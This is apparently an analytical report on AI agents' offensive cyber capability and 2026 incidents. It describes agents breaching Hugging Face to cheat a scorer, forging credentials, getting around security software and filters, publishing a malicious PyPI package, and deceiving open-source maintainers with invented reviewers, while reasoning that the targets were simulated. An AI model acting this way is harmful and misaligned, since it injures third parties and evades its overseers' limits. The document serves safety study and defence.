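The disagreement is smaller than it first appears. In its shorter summary, OpenAI accepts that in many cases, reasoning about the scorer kept agents working on Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag. ZeroPath quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the intrusion was "an attempt to cheat the evaluation", which is true on either account.

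An agent's motive matters a good deal to a firm trying to predict whether it might become a target. The table applies the three most common motives to the booking firm, which has no connection with AI testing. The counts overlap because an agent could have more than one motive.

| What the agents hoped to get | Agents with this motive, out of 100 | Where such an agent would look | Does the booking firm qualify? |
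|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 | Organisations that built, ran or stored the test | No |
| Solutions or recorded runs | 89 | Hosts of datasets, code and logs | Probably not |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 | Anyone with a reachable machine or a leaked password | Yes |

The bottom row is the worrying one for ordinary firms. As far as anyone has reported, the agents used the storage account at Organization 1 only because a leaked credential gave them access, and they kept the Modal customer's container as a base even though it held no solutions.

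Hugging Face was a more predictable choice. On 9 July, the agent that started the board noticed that the site hosted a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at CyberGym, and asked whether anyone had credentials. Later, the agent that coordinated much of the board's work hoped that Hugging Face's infrastructure might be connected to the ExploitGym targets. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest, whereas a person who broke into a company for money would be unlikely to leave for that reason.

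### A wiki, a backup server and a LinkedIn post

The spreadsheet case suggests that the mechanism can start from an ordinary task, but it happened in training, where the model's work was scored, as it is in benchmarks. Most office work is not scored. A better test would use finished commercial models in an ordinary company. *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, published in March 2026 by Irregular, a firm that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, comes fairly close. Irregular built a working network for a fictional company, MegaCorp, and staffed it with agents based on publicly available models. None of the agents' standing instructions mentioned hacking or security.

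In the most relevant experiment, two agents answered staff questions from an internal wiki. A lead agent assigned the work to an analyst agent, which had a shell and a wiki login. A user asked when the chief executive would step down and who would take over, but the answer was only in a restricted document. The analyst rightly reported that its login didn't permit access. However, Irregular had told the lead agent "Do not take no for an answer!" and instructed it to have its subordinates work creatively around obstacles. The lead agent invented an emergency and ordered the analyst to exploit any vulnerability it could find. The analyst then read the wiki software's source code, found a secret key that the developers had left in it, forged an administrator's login and returned the answer to the user.

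The other two experiments began with a malicious user, so they are weaker evidence of goal expansion. In one, the user asked an agent running a backup server to archive a file that was actually malware. The server's security software blocked the download, and the agent usually stopped there. In one run, however, it tried to switch the software off and found that it lacked permission. It then came across an administrator's password in an unrelated script, used that instead, and downloaded the malware. In the other experiment, a user falsely claimed that management had approved a LinkedIn post containing a system's login details. Most runs ended in refusal. In others, the agent that wrote posts talked the reviewing agent out of its objections, and they disguised the password so that the company's filter missed it.

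Irregular identifies four factors that seemed to contribute:

- Autonomy for generic action, such as a shell that will run any command.
- A sense of agency, which operators encourage with instructions to be creative or to treat a task as urgent.
- Environmental cues and obstacles, such as an "access denied" message or a link to a list of known security flaws.
- Feedback loops between agents, where one may not stop and the other can't proceed.

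These match the steps in the May and July cases quite well. The "access denied" page is the blocked route, the shell allows a search for other tools, and the forceful instructions take the place of the score used in training. The wiki agents received no points for an answer, so the mechanism apparently needs only a goal that the agent treats as compulsory.

Irregular's experiments show that commercial models can behave this way under prompts that a hurried developer might write, but not how often this would happen in a real company. Irregular gives no success rates, does not name the models, and reports no runs with the forceful wording removed. It also put an exploitable key and a stray password where agents could find them. The experiments can't show which of the four factors matters most, although the instruction never to accept a refusal is an obvious candidate and is easy to delete.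 Irregular warns against relying on wording alone, because adding "but not malicious" to an instruction to be creative is not a dependable fix.

Irregular also mentions two cases outside its laboratory. A Reddit user reported that in February 2026, a coding agent trying to stop a web server met an authentication barrier and found another way to gain full control of the machine. In the second case, a model collected login tokens from its environment, including one it had identified as belonging to a different user.

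### Training a model to stop

To address what it calls "difficult tasks without a safe exit", OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did, and that reward an agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. In the earlier example with 100 attempts, an honest report of failure would no longer score 0.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to see whether models faced with hard or impossible tasks would go beyond what it had authorised. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48 per cent of cases. OpenAI reports a figure of zero for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. It also reports that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to get around controls or take excessive access in realistic workplace tests.

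In AISI's tests, by contrast, Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in simulated environments. These attacks compromise software or a service that the eventual victim relies on. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the simulated targets were people who maintain open-source software, and that Astra also created fake identities. Socket sells protection against supply-chain attacks, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but it takes these details from OpenAI's account of the outside tests.

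The same model looks perfect in one test and poor in another, possibly in part because OpenAI designed its test around the July incident while also training its models against the behaviours seen there. Good results on such a test may not carry over to situations that look different.

### Was July an outlier?

OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as "an outlier scenario", the result of a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long runs, and messages that led agents away from their goals. It is probably right that this combination is rare. Few organisations launch tens of thousands of agents at once, tell them to write exploits, give some of them very large reasoning budgets, and provide a shared server where they can exchange information.

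Each of these conditions is much more common on its own. Many ordinary tasks cannot be completed as written because a link has expired, a colleague has moved a file or an account lacks a permission. Developers want persistent agents, and OpenAI describes persistence as crucial for complex work. Messages between agents that are meant to be independent are rarer in ordinary firms, but Irregular produced a similar kind of pressure with only two agents doing ordinary jobs.

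The May case is the best evidence against treating the whole July episode as a fluke. A single agent with a spreadsheet and no messages from anyone tried to exploit the package server, but it had neither a working exploit nor hundreds of other agents to help find one. The rare combination in July seems to have contributed more to the attack's success and scale than to the first attempt to go beyond the task.

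An agent working on the booking firm's failing build could face the same choice. Suppose the build needs a file from a private repository that the agent's token doesn't cover, and somebody has left a cloud credential in the script. Neither would be unusual. The agent can report the missing permission or try the credential. Production safeguards make it less likely to try the credential, and most agents would presumably stop and ask.

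## How long an operation current systems can carry out

An agent at the booking firm that tries the stray credential has taken one unauthorised step. To reach the customer database, it would still have to work out what the credential opens, get into the right system and recover from whatever goes wrong. Models used to be poor at this kind of sustained work, even when they could do each part of it. In April 2026, a model for the first time completed a simulated intrusion that would take a human expert about 20 hours. By December, two models had solved a harder network in every run that went to the end.

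### Time horizons

Agents and people work at different speeds, so testers usually measure a task's length by the time an expert would need to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length it can complete with a given reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies this measure to hacking, using self-contained tasks such as exploiting a weakness in a web application or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It allowed each model 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per task, then calculated the task length at which the model would succeed 80 per cent of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

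In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated that the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months. The horizon would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, so it doesn't depend heavily on one model. AISI gets a similar figure, 4.2 months, from METR's tests of general software work.

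Two models then rose well above this trend. AISI has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and solved the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit. These tasks are too short to show whether either model could complete one that takes an expert 20 hours, or 200. In May, AISI was unsure whether the two models had started a faster trend. Its token limit makes the estimated horizons too short, and the small number of long tasks could make them too short or too long.

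### The Last Ones

A cyber range is a simulated network for practising or measuring attacks. Unlike separate tasks, it tests whether an agent can use the result of one step to take the next. AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a 32-step attack on it, which AISI estimates would take an expert roughly 20 hours. The agent starts with network access but no credentials, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It has to find vulnerabilities, steal credentials and move from one compromised machine to others (lateral movement).

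AISI normally gives a leading model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each. In April 2026, it reported the first completed runs. Claude Mythos Preview had finished three of ten and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. By May, AISI had tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished six of ten.

The latest results are from July. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 finished the range once and averaged 17 steps, against 28.5 for the leading American models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* ranks GPT-5.6 Sol first on the range, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

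| Model | Reported in 2026 | Runs of The Last Ones finished |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 |
| Strongest closed models | July | 6 or 7 of 10 |

The gain from three to six successes in ten runs between the two versions of Mythos Preview could partly be luck, because ten runs give only a rough estimate. Three successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, and six with about 26 to 88 per cent. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the newer version also finished three of ten runs on a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before.

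### The arithmetic of a long chain

Even a small error rate per step greatly reduces the chance of finishing all 32 steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of finishing is p^32. A finishing rate of 30 per cent implies that about 96.3 per cent of steps succeed, and a rate of 60 per cent implies about 98.4 per cent. Under this assumption, Mythos Preview could have doubled its finishing rate by cutting its failures from 3.7 to 1.6 per cent of steps.

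An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.7^10, or just under 3 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is about 97 per cent.

| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing 32 steps | Chance of at least one finish in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 29% |
| 95% | 19% | 88% |
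| 96.3% | 30% | 97% |
| 98.4% | 60% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 72% | Over 99.9% |

Retries are fairly cheap. AISI puts a full-length run with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85, so ten would cost about $850.

Many real attack paths are also much shorter than 32 steps. The booking firm's stolen-password path has three, and an agent with a 96.3 per cent success rate per step would complete it 89 per cent of the time. The firm therefore can't rely on an agent failing partway, though the 89 per cent figure doesn't measure how likely anyone is to use an agent this way.

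The independence assumption is useful for a first estimate but wrong in several respects, one of which is that some steps are harder than others. If all 32 were equally hard, a model that finished 30 per cent of its runs would complete about 18 steps on average, and its failed runs would stop around step 12. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, which means that its seven failed runs got to about step 18. Seven runs are weak evidence, but AISI has also seen GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, keep pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then get stuck. AISI can't tell from this whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

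Suppose instead that the chain has 28 easy steps, each with a 99.5 per cent chance of success, and four hard ones, each with a 75 per cent chance. An agent would finish the chain about 27 per cent of the time, close to the result for equal steps. If a person took over the four hard steps and always succeeded, the rate would rise to 87 per cent. It would rise just as much if a model became that reliable at the four hard steps and improved at nothing else, so progress on a range can be sudden even if the underlying skills improve gradually.

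An agent can also retry most steps. If it solves a step half the time, five independent tries give it a 97 per cent chance of getting through. A larger token budget therefore makes an agent somewhat more reliable, and AISI expects results on its ranges to keep improving with budgets above 100 million tokens.

Information carries over between steps as well. A credential found early may give access at several later steps, while a mistaken belief about the network can undermine every step that follows. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, which covers models up to late 2025, identifies this as one of their main weaknesses. The models often chose good individual commands but lost track of the network, drifted into side tasks or failed to change course when a route was blocked.

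Whole attempts aren't independent either. If a model could always break into three networks in ten and never into the other seven, the chance that at least one of ten attempts on a given network succeeds would be 30 per cent, compared with 97 per cent if the attempts were independent. Differences between networks can't fully explain the results on The Last Ones, because the network is the same in every run and Mythos Preview finished only some of them. For an unfamiliar company, the chance of success presumably lies between these two cases. Early failures may also alert the company and make later attempts harder. Attempts that share discoveries, as OpenAI's agents did in July, should succeed more often than the calculation for independent attempts suggests.

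### Zero Energy

The Last Ones has weak defences and a way in that its designers planted. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes AISI's next major test, which used its hardest range so far, with stronger controls and no planted way in.

The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate Windows domains for corporate work, management and research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists protections including single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on each machine that blocks suspicious activity. AISI told the agents to gain administrative control of the research systems and gave them no further guidance.

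GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer of the two OpenAI models, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault ended a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had led on The Last Ones in July, failed every time, so a good score on one range is weak evidence of success on a harder one. Twelve successes in 12 runs leave very little doubt that a model can do the task, but its reliability is less certain, because a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would succeed in all 12 about one time in twenty.

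The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours of wall-clock time, at a cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours, at $429. One agent can therefore pursue a single objective for almost two days and still reach it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

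The chain arithmetic is of little use here because the agents had to find their own route, so there was no fixed list of steps to count. According to AISI's technical report, they formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned across systems and repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. It resembles the cycle of observing, guessing and testing that, a year earlier, Irregular had found models unable to sustain.

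An error in the range's router made the test easier by letting the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI calls this a position of "assumed compromise" in a passage Mathur quotes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The agents still had no login credentials. AISI plans to test outside and inside starting positions separately in the next version.

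### What the ranges leave out

Neither range is a copy of a real company, and the differences don't all bias the results in the same direction.

| Difference from a real attack | Where it applies | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody responds to alerts | Both ranges | Too high for a firm that watches its network |
| Noisy behaviour carries no penalty | The Last Ones | Too high for the same firm |
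| Weak defences and a planted route | The Last Ones | Too high for a hardened network, less so for a neglected one |
| The agent starts with internal access | Both ranges, in Zero Energy by accident | Too high for an outside attacker, but not for an agent the firm runs itself |
| No cloud services, real users or legacy systems | Zero Energy | Could go either way |
| Limited budget, simple tooling and no human help | Both ranges | Too low |
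| Developers' safeguards switched off | Tests of closed models | Too high for the commercial product |

Defenders are probably the most important omission from these tests. An agent that can fail a thousand times without consequence has a much easier task than one that loses its access after the tenth attempt. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that the Zero Energy results provide no evidence "that a model could evade a capable security operations team". Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also suggests that this omission matters. The model solved every network attack exercise but only 52 per cent of the evasion exercises, almost exactly the score of GPT-5.6 Sol.

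Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This finding and AISI's result can both be right, despite the apparent contradiction, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. AISI's network was strong by the standards of ordinary companies, but one Windows protection was off because it didn't work well inside the simulation, and the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The word matters because OpenAI uses it to define its highest level of cyber risk. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. Zero Energy comes close to demonstrating this, apart from the undefended network and the head start.

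The lack of defenders on the range matters less for many firms, though, because a small company may also have nobody to read its alerts at night. Haigh thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks by themselves, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees. The breach of Hugging Face is some evidence from a real company with real defences, but it involved hundreds of agents, and their operators had not asked for it.

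How realistic the ranges' starting position is also depends on the threat source. An outside criminal first has to break in, which neither range measured properly. An agent that the booking firm runs on its own build machine is already inside, often with a valid credential, so it would start with more access than the ranges give it.

### Attackers who direct agents

Criminals and spies can use an agent that can't complete an operation alone, because they can take over at the hard steps. An early example is the campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and named GTG-1002. Anthropic attributes it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which tricked Anthropic's coding agent by presenting the work as defensive testing. By Anthropic's account, the model carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals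 and government, and people stepped in at a few decision points. A small number of the intrusions succeeded.

The estimate of 80 to 90 per cent calls for caution because it comes from the company whose product the attackers used, and because it doesn't account for some steps being harder than others. In the invented chain with four hard steps, the model would do 88 per cent of the steps and still depend on a person for most of its success. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the attackers' tools were mostly open source and unsophisticated, and that people had to check the model's work because it exaggerated its findings and invented some results. Irregular concludes that humans kept control of targeting, verification and key decisions. GTG-1002 is better evidence that agents let a skilled team attack more targets at once than that agents can replace the team.

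ARTEX, an open-source program released in July 2026, connects AI agents to standard hacking tools and lets the user choose the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports on an FBI alert from 13 November. Attackers had used ARTEX since at least August, and some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. In attacks on South Korean financial institutions, they took personal data on about 67,000 people.

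iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* describes further cases. South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, most of them carried out with ARTEX, in which the group stole about 8.2 million records. Another group, Storm-0940, used ARTEX after compromising a backup service from the software company ConnectWise. It tried to get into more than 2,250 of the service's customer environments, and the security firm Huntress identified at least 162 that it had compromised.

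That is a success rate of at least 7 per cent, far below the rates on AISI's ranges, even though the attackers already had a supplier's access. The figures for a Chinese espionage group called Vapor Panda are less certain. iAfrica, citing research by the security firm CrowdStrike, reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* also cites CrowdStrike but reports that the group breached about 140 targets in 11 days. The two reports may count "targets" differently, or one may be wrong, so neither figure is yet a sound basis for a success rate.

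Attackers can do a lot of harm with a low success rate if each attempt costs little. The FBI found that attackers mostly used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, because these were cheap and capable enough, and had no obvious guardrails when the user presented the work as a security test. AISI found that a different DeepSeek model, V4-Pro, got less far on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was itself well behind the best model. Much of the current damage therefore seems to require only large numbers of short attempts against weak targets, with a person choosing the targets and following up the successes, rather than a model that can finish a 32-step chain.

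Government agencies broadly agree with this reading. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), by the American cyber agency CISA, says that the agency had responded to "numerous incidents" of this type at federal, state and local bodies and critical infrastructure organisations by November. It finds that the attacks use the same techniques and vulnerabilities as before, but at greater speed and scale. CISA would not say how many federal bodies the attacks had affected, according to Greig's *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026). In Britain, the NCSC reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The attack in that headline, on the department that pays state benefits, is weaker evidence. The prime minister said that AI tools appeared to have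 enabled it, but investigators have not published a finding.

### How soon open-weight models catch up

A developer that runs its own model can block dangerous requests, ban users or withdraw the model. It loses most of these options when it releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The delay before open-weight models match the best closed ones is therefore roughly how long defenders have to prepare for attackers who face no such controls.

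In July 2026, AISI put that delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Both figures in the new estimate come from GLM-5.2, released in June. On individual hacking tasks it performed like Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, but on cyber ranges it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier. AISI treats the cyber range result as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks.

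Kimi K3's results suggest that open-weight models can lag closed ones by less in some abilities than in others. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones about three months after AISI reported the first completion by a closed model, and TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot has since released its weights. However, in a test of writing exploits for 41 flaws in a browser component, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code, while the best closed models did so for 20 flaws on average. A model can be good at using known kinds of weakness across a network but poor at building a difficult exploit.

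If open-weight models keep trailing closed ones by the same delay, they would match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, between January and April 2027. Haigh uses a delay of four to six months and says only that this will probably happen during 2027. AISI does not claim that open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps by closed ones.

### Have autonomous attacks arrived?

The systems described so far either work in a test or have people directing them. A highly autonomous cyber-capable agent would plan and carry out attacks on well-defended networks over weeks or months without continuous oversight. If nobody supplied its resources, it would also have to find its own computers and money and survive attempts to shut it down. A simple extrapolation from older trends, in which horizons doubled every seven months for software tasks and every eight for cyber tasks, suggests that such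 agents will be feasible around 2028 to 2030.

The newer doubling time brings that date forward. If the best model could reliably complete 12-hour tasks in April 2026, and a serious campaign takes an expert about a month of work, or 160 hours, the horizon would have to double about 3.7 times. That would happen by late 2028 if each doubling takes eight months, and by autumn 2027 if each takes 4.7 months. But the horizon is measured on tidy tasks with no opponent, so these dates are for performance in the laboratory and don't account for defenders who notice the agent and start closing accounts.

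Others argue that the expected wave of automated attacks never came. Irregular wrote in late 2025 that there had been no large-scale, fully automated compromises because models could solve contained puzzles but could not cope with open-ended networks. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that AI exploits existing gaps at greater scale and "does not yet create access where cyber-hygiene is sound". Most real attacks fit this description. According to the NCSC's annual figures, reported in ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways: an exposed application, phishing, misuse of a valid account or an exposed remote service.

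Both halves of that view are now dated. Zero Energy was a reasonably well-kept network, and two models got through it by devising their own methods, though they had the head start and faced no opposition. The field reports from August onwards also make it hard to argue that mass attacks with AI agents are still to come. The narrower claim about autonomy remains largely true, because people still appear to choose the victims and collect the proceeds. The July intrusion is the main exception on the choice of victim, and it lasted days rather than months.

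Attackers have also begun to automate how they get some of the resources they need. Between 3 October and 5 November, Amazon's decoy systems recorded ARTEX agents stealing keys to commercial AI models. The agents then used the stolen keys to run their search for more keys, and the victims paid for the computing. Amazon linked the activity, with moderate confidence, to several groups connected with China, so people probably set the operation up.

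## When an agent cannot tell whether its target is real or permitted

A cyber range is a safe place to practise attacks only if everything the agent can reach belongs to the exercise. In 2026 several tests did not meet that condition, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta attacked organisations that were not part of the tests. Unlike the agents that reached Hugging Face, most of these models had no barrier to break through. They found an open connection and misjudged what it connected to.

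### Real, permitted and part of the exercise

Environmental ambiguity is uncertainty about whether a system is real or simulated, and whether it is in scope. The two are easy to confuse. Suppose the booking firm asks an agent to attack a practice copy of its website, and the agent finds a database full of names. Even if the agent knew whether the names were invented or belonged to customers, it would not know whether the database was in scope. A real customer database may be in scope, because companies often pay people to attack their live systems, and a database of invented names may be off limits, for instance because it holds the test's answers.

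The agent can also misjudge who it is dealing with. Whoever replies to its email could be a tester playing a part, another AI model, or an employee who has never heard of the exercise. A simulated network that can send email can lead to a real person, so an agent that correctly recognises the machines as simulated may still wrongly assume that the people are too.

### Seven runs at Anthropic

After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Across six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise in an environment run by Irregular, the firm behind the MegaCorp experiments. The prompts set no limits on where to look for the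 flag and falsely stated that the agents had no internet access.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) raised the count to four incidents and seven runs, because the first search had missed some transcripts. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

Claude Opus 4.7 accounts for four of the seven runs. Its exercise involved a fictional company with nearly the same name as a real one. After failing against the intended target, the model searched more widely, found the real company's website and attacked it. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded users' email addresses, read their data and deleted an account. It wrote that these were real users, but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the name matched and the exercise network could reach the site.

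Claude Mythos 5 made a different mistake. It read a document that told the fictional company's employees to install a package from PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. No package of that name existed, so the model decided to publish a malicious one. PyPI required an email address, and the email providers the model tried required a phone number. Phone numbers cost money, so at one point the model looked for cryptocurrency. It eventually found a free email provider that PyPI accepted. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors that routinely scan new packages. One of them leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the vendor's live database.

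Early in that run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern by reasoning that the environment was staged. Its evidence was the year 2026 on the systems' clocks and the websites' security certificates, which came from genuine authorities that it did not recognise. When the vendors' scanners began to install the package, Mythos 5 concluded that they were scripted actors.

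The third model was an internal research model. When its target shut down automatically after 24 hours, the model went looking for it. It spent roughly 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet it had found was real, and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It then scanned about 9,000 targets, mistook the machines near its target on the network for ones set up for other contestants, and broke into one. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

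The first search missed one incident, which happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The agent accidentally made its target unreachable, saw that the task was now impossible and tried to quit. The command to quit failed because of an error in Anthropic's test software. The agent tried to quit seven more times during the run. Between attempts, it found a way to the internet, broke into a stranger's machine and read one person's private information. It never called the environment simulated, but it treated whatever it found as part of the exercise.

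### The maintainer who refused

In the test that AISI's *Incident Report* describes, AISI deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it disabled the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It ran seven models on two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. In ten of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

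In the most serious run, Mythos 5 failed using the methods the exercise intended. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), it then noticed that a machine on the simulated network regularly connected to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It wrongly concluded that a stranger's open-source project there belonged to the system it had to attack, and proposed a malicious change to its code.

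A project maintainer had to approve the change. The agent invented several people to vouch for it, including a supposedly independent reviewer. A diagram from AISI's technical paper, reproduced by Willison, shows that the agent also emailed both maintainers under false names. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment, which the agent was briefly able to access. The maintainer still refused to approve the change. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

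Some of this happened because a faulty prompt led the agent, in a number of runs, to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not told them to leave the public internet alone or to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

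Anthropic and AISI each published a follow-up on 23 October. Infobae reports that the model, in its reasoning, described the project's maintainers as part of the simulation but other users in the same conversation as real. These claims are hard to reconcile. Anthropic had seen something similar when it recreated these situations in a simulator. In 24 per cent of the runs where Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but called whoever it met there bots or actors. In the other 76 per cent, it seemed to treat everything as simulated. It never did severe harm while saying that both the systems and the people were real. Believing that both were real might have stopped it, or it might have adopted whichever belief let it continue.

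| Agent | What it concluded | Where it went wrong | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | The company is real and takes part in the exercise | Scope | The target stopped responding |
| Mythos 5, PyPI | The internet is simulated and the scanners are scripted | Reality, and the programs it met | Time ran out |
| Research model | The internet is a replica and the neighbours are other contestants' targets | Reality and scope | It recognised a real company |
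| Early Opus 4.6 | The machines belong to the exercise | Scope | Its token budget ran out |
| Mythos 5, GitHub | The project belongs to the target and its maintainers are simulated | Scope, and the people it met | Time ran out |

### Irregular's part

Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* reports OpenAI's statement of 4 August that its models, like Anthropic's, had reached the public internet through a misconfiguration while Irregular was testing them. Meta then disclosed that its model had exploited a vulnerability in a third party's service. The News cites a report that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, altered the internal systems of the company it breached.

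Irregular told Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed and involved no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". Irregular also said that no issues remained open and that it was preparing a white paper on containment.

This account seems accurate but incomplete. An agent that leaves a sandbox through an open exit hasn't escaped it, and Anthropic also says that its models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. ComplexDiscovery warns against conflating out-of-scope behaviour with a sandbox escape. But the distinction is little comfort to the organisations that the models broke into, and an unsophisticated attack that succeeds is still an intrusion. Irregular also has a commercial reason to present the fault as small, because all three developers are its clients. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party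 model testers* (2026) describes the scrutiny that followed.

The words "exact same" are also the most worrying part of the statement, because they mean that a single fault exposed the tests of several developers, a common-cause failure. The early Opus 4.6 found a route to the internet in January, and the research model later used the same one. Nobody noticed the problem until Anthropic's review in July. Anthropic accepts part of the blame. It describes a misunderstanding with Irregular and says that either company could have checked the routes to the internet beforehand.

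### How far a clue should move an agent

An agent's belief that it is in a simulation can be reasonable at the start and become unreasonable an hour later as evidence accumulates. Under Bayes' rule, the updated odds that the environment is real equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be in a real environment than in a simulated one.

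Suppose an agent is 99 per cent sure that it is in a simulation, so the odds that its environment is real are 1 to 99. It then sees something that is 20 times more likely to appear on the real internet than in a simulation. The odds become 20 to 99, so the probability that the environment is real is 20/119, or about 17 per cent. The agent should still think a simulation is more likely, but with much less confidence. A second independent clue of the same strength would raise the probability to about 80 per cent, and a third to almost 99 per cent.

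Realistic ranges weaken the clues that a target is real. If a certain kind of web page turns up in 80 per cent of searches on the real internet and 4 per cent of searches in a crude range, the ratio is 20. If the designers improve the range until the page turns up in 40 per cent of searches there, the ratio falls to 2, and finding the page raises the agent's estimate that the target is real only from 1 per cent to about 2. Anthropic argued in its defence in July that ranges commonly include realistic details, so a realistic target doesn't prove much.

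The research model even supposed that the range copied the entire internet. Such a copy would produce nearly all the same clues as the real internet, so no single clue could be strong evidence against it. But a complete copy is far less likely to begin with than an ordinary range. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 98.9 per cent that it is on an ordinary range, 1 per cent that it is on the real internet and 0.1 per cent that it is on a full copy. If evidence then rules out the ordinary range, the real internet is ten times as likely as a full copy, so the agent should be about 91 per cent sure that it is on the real internet.

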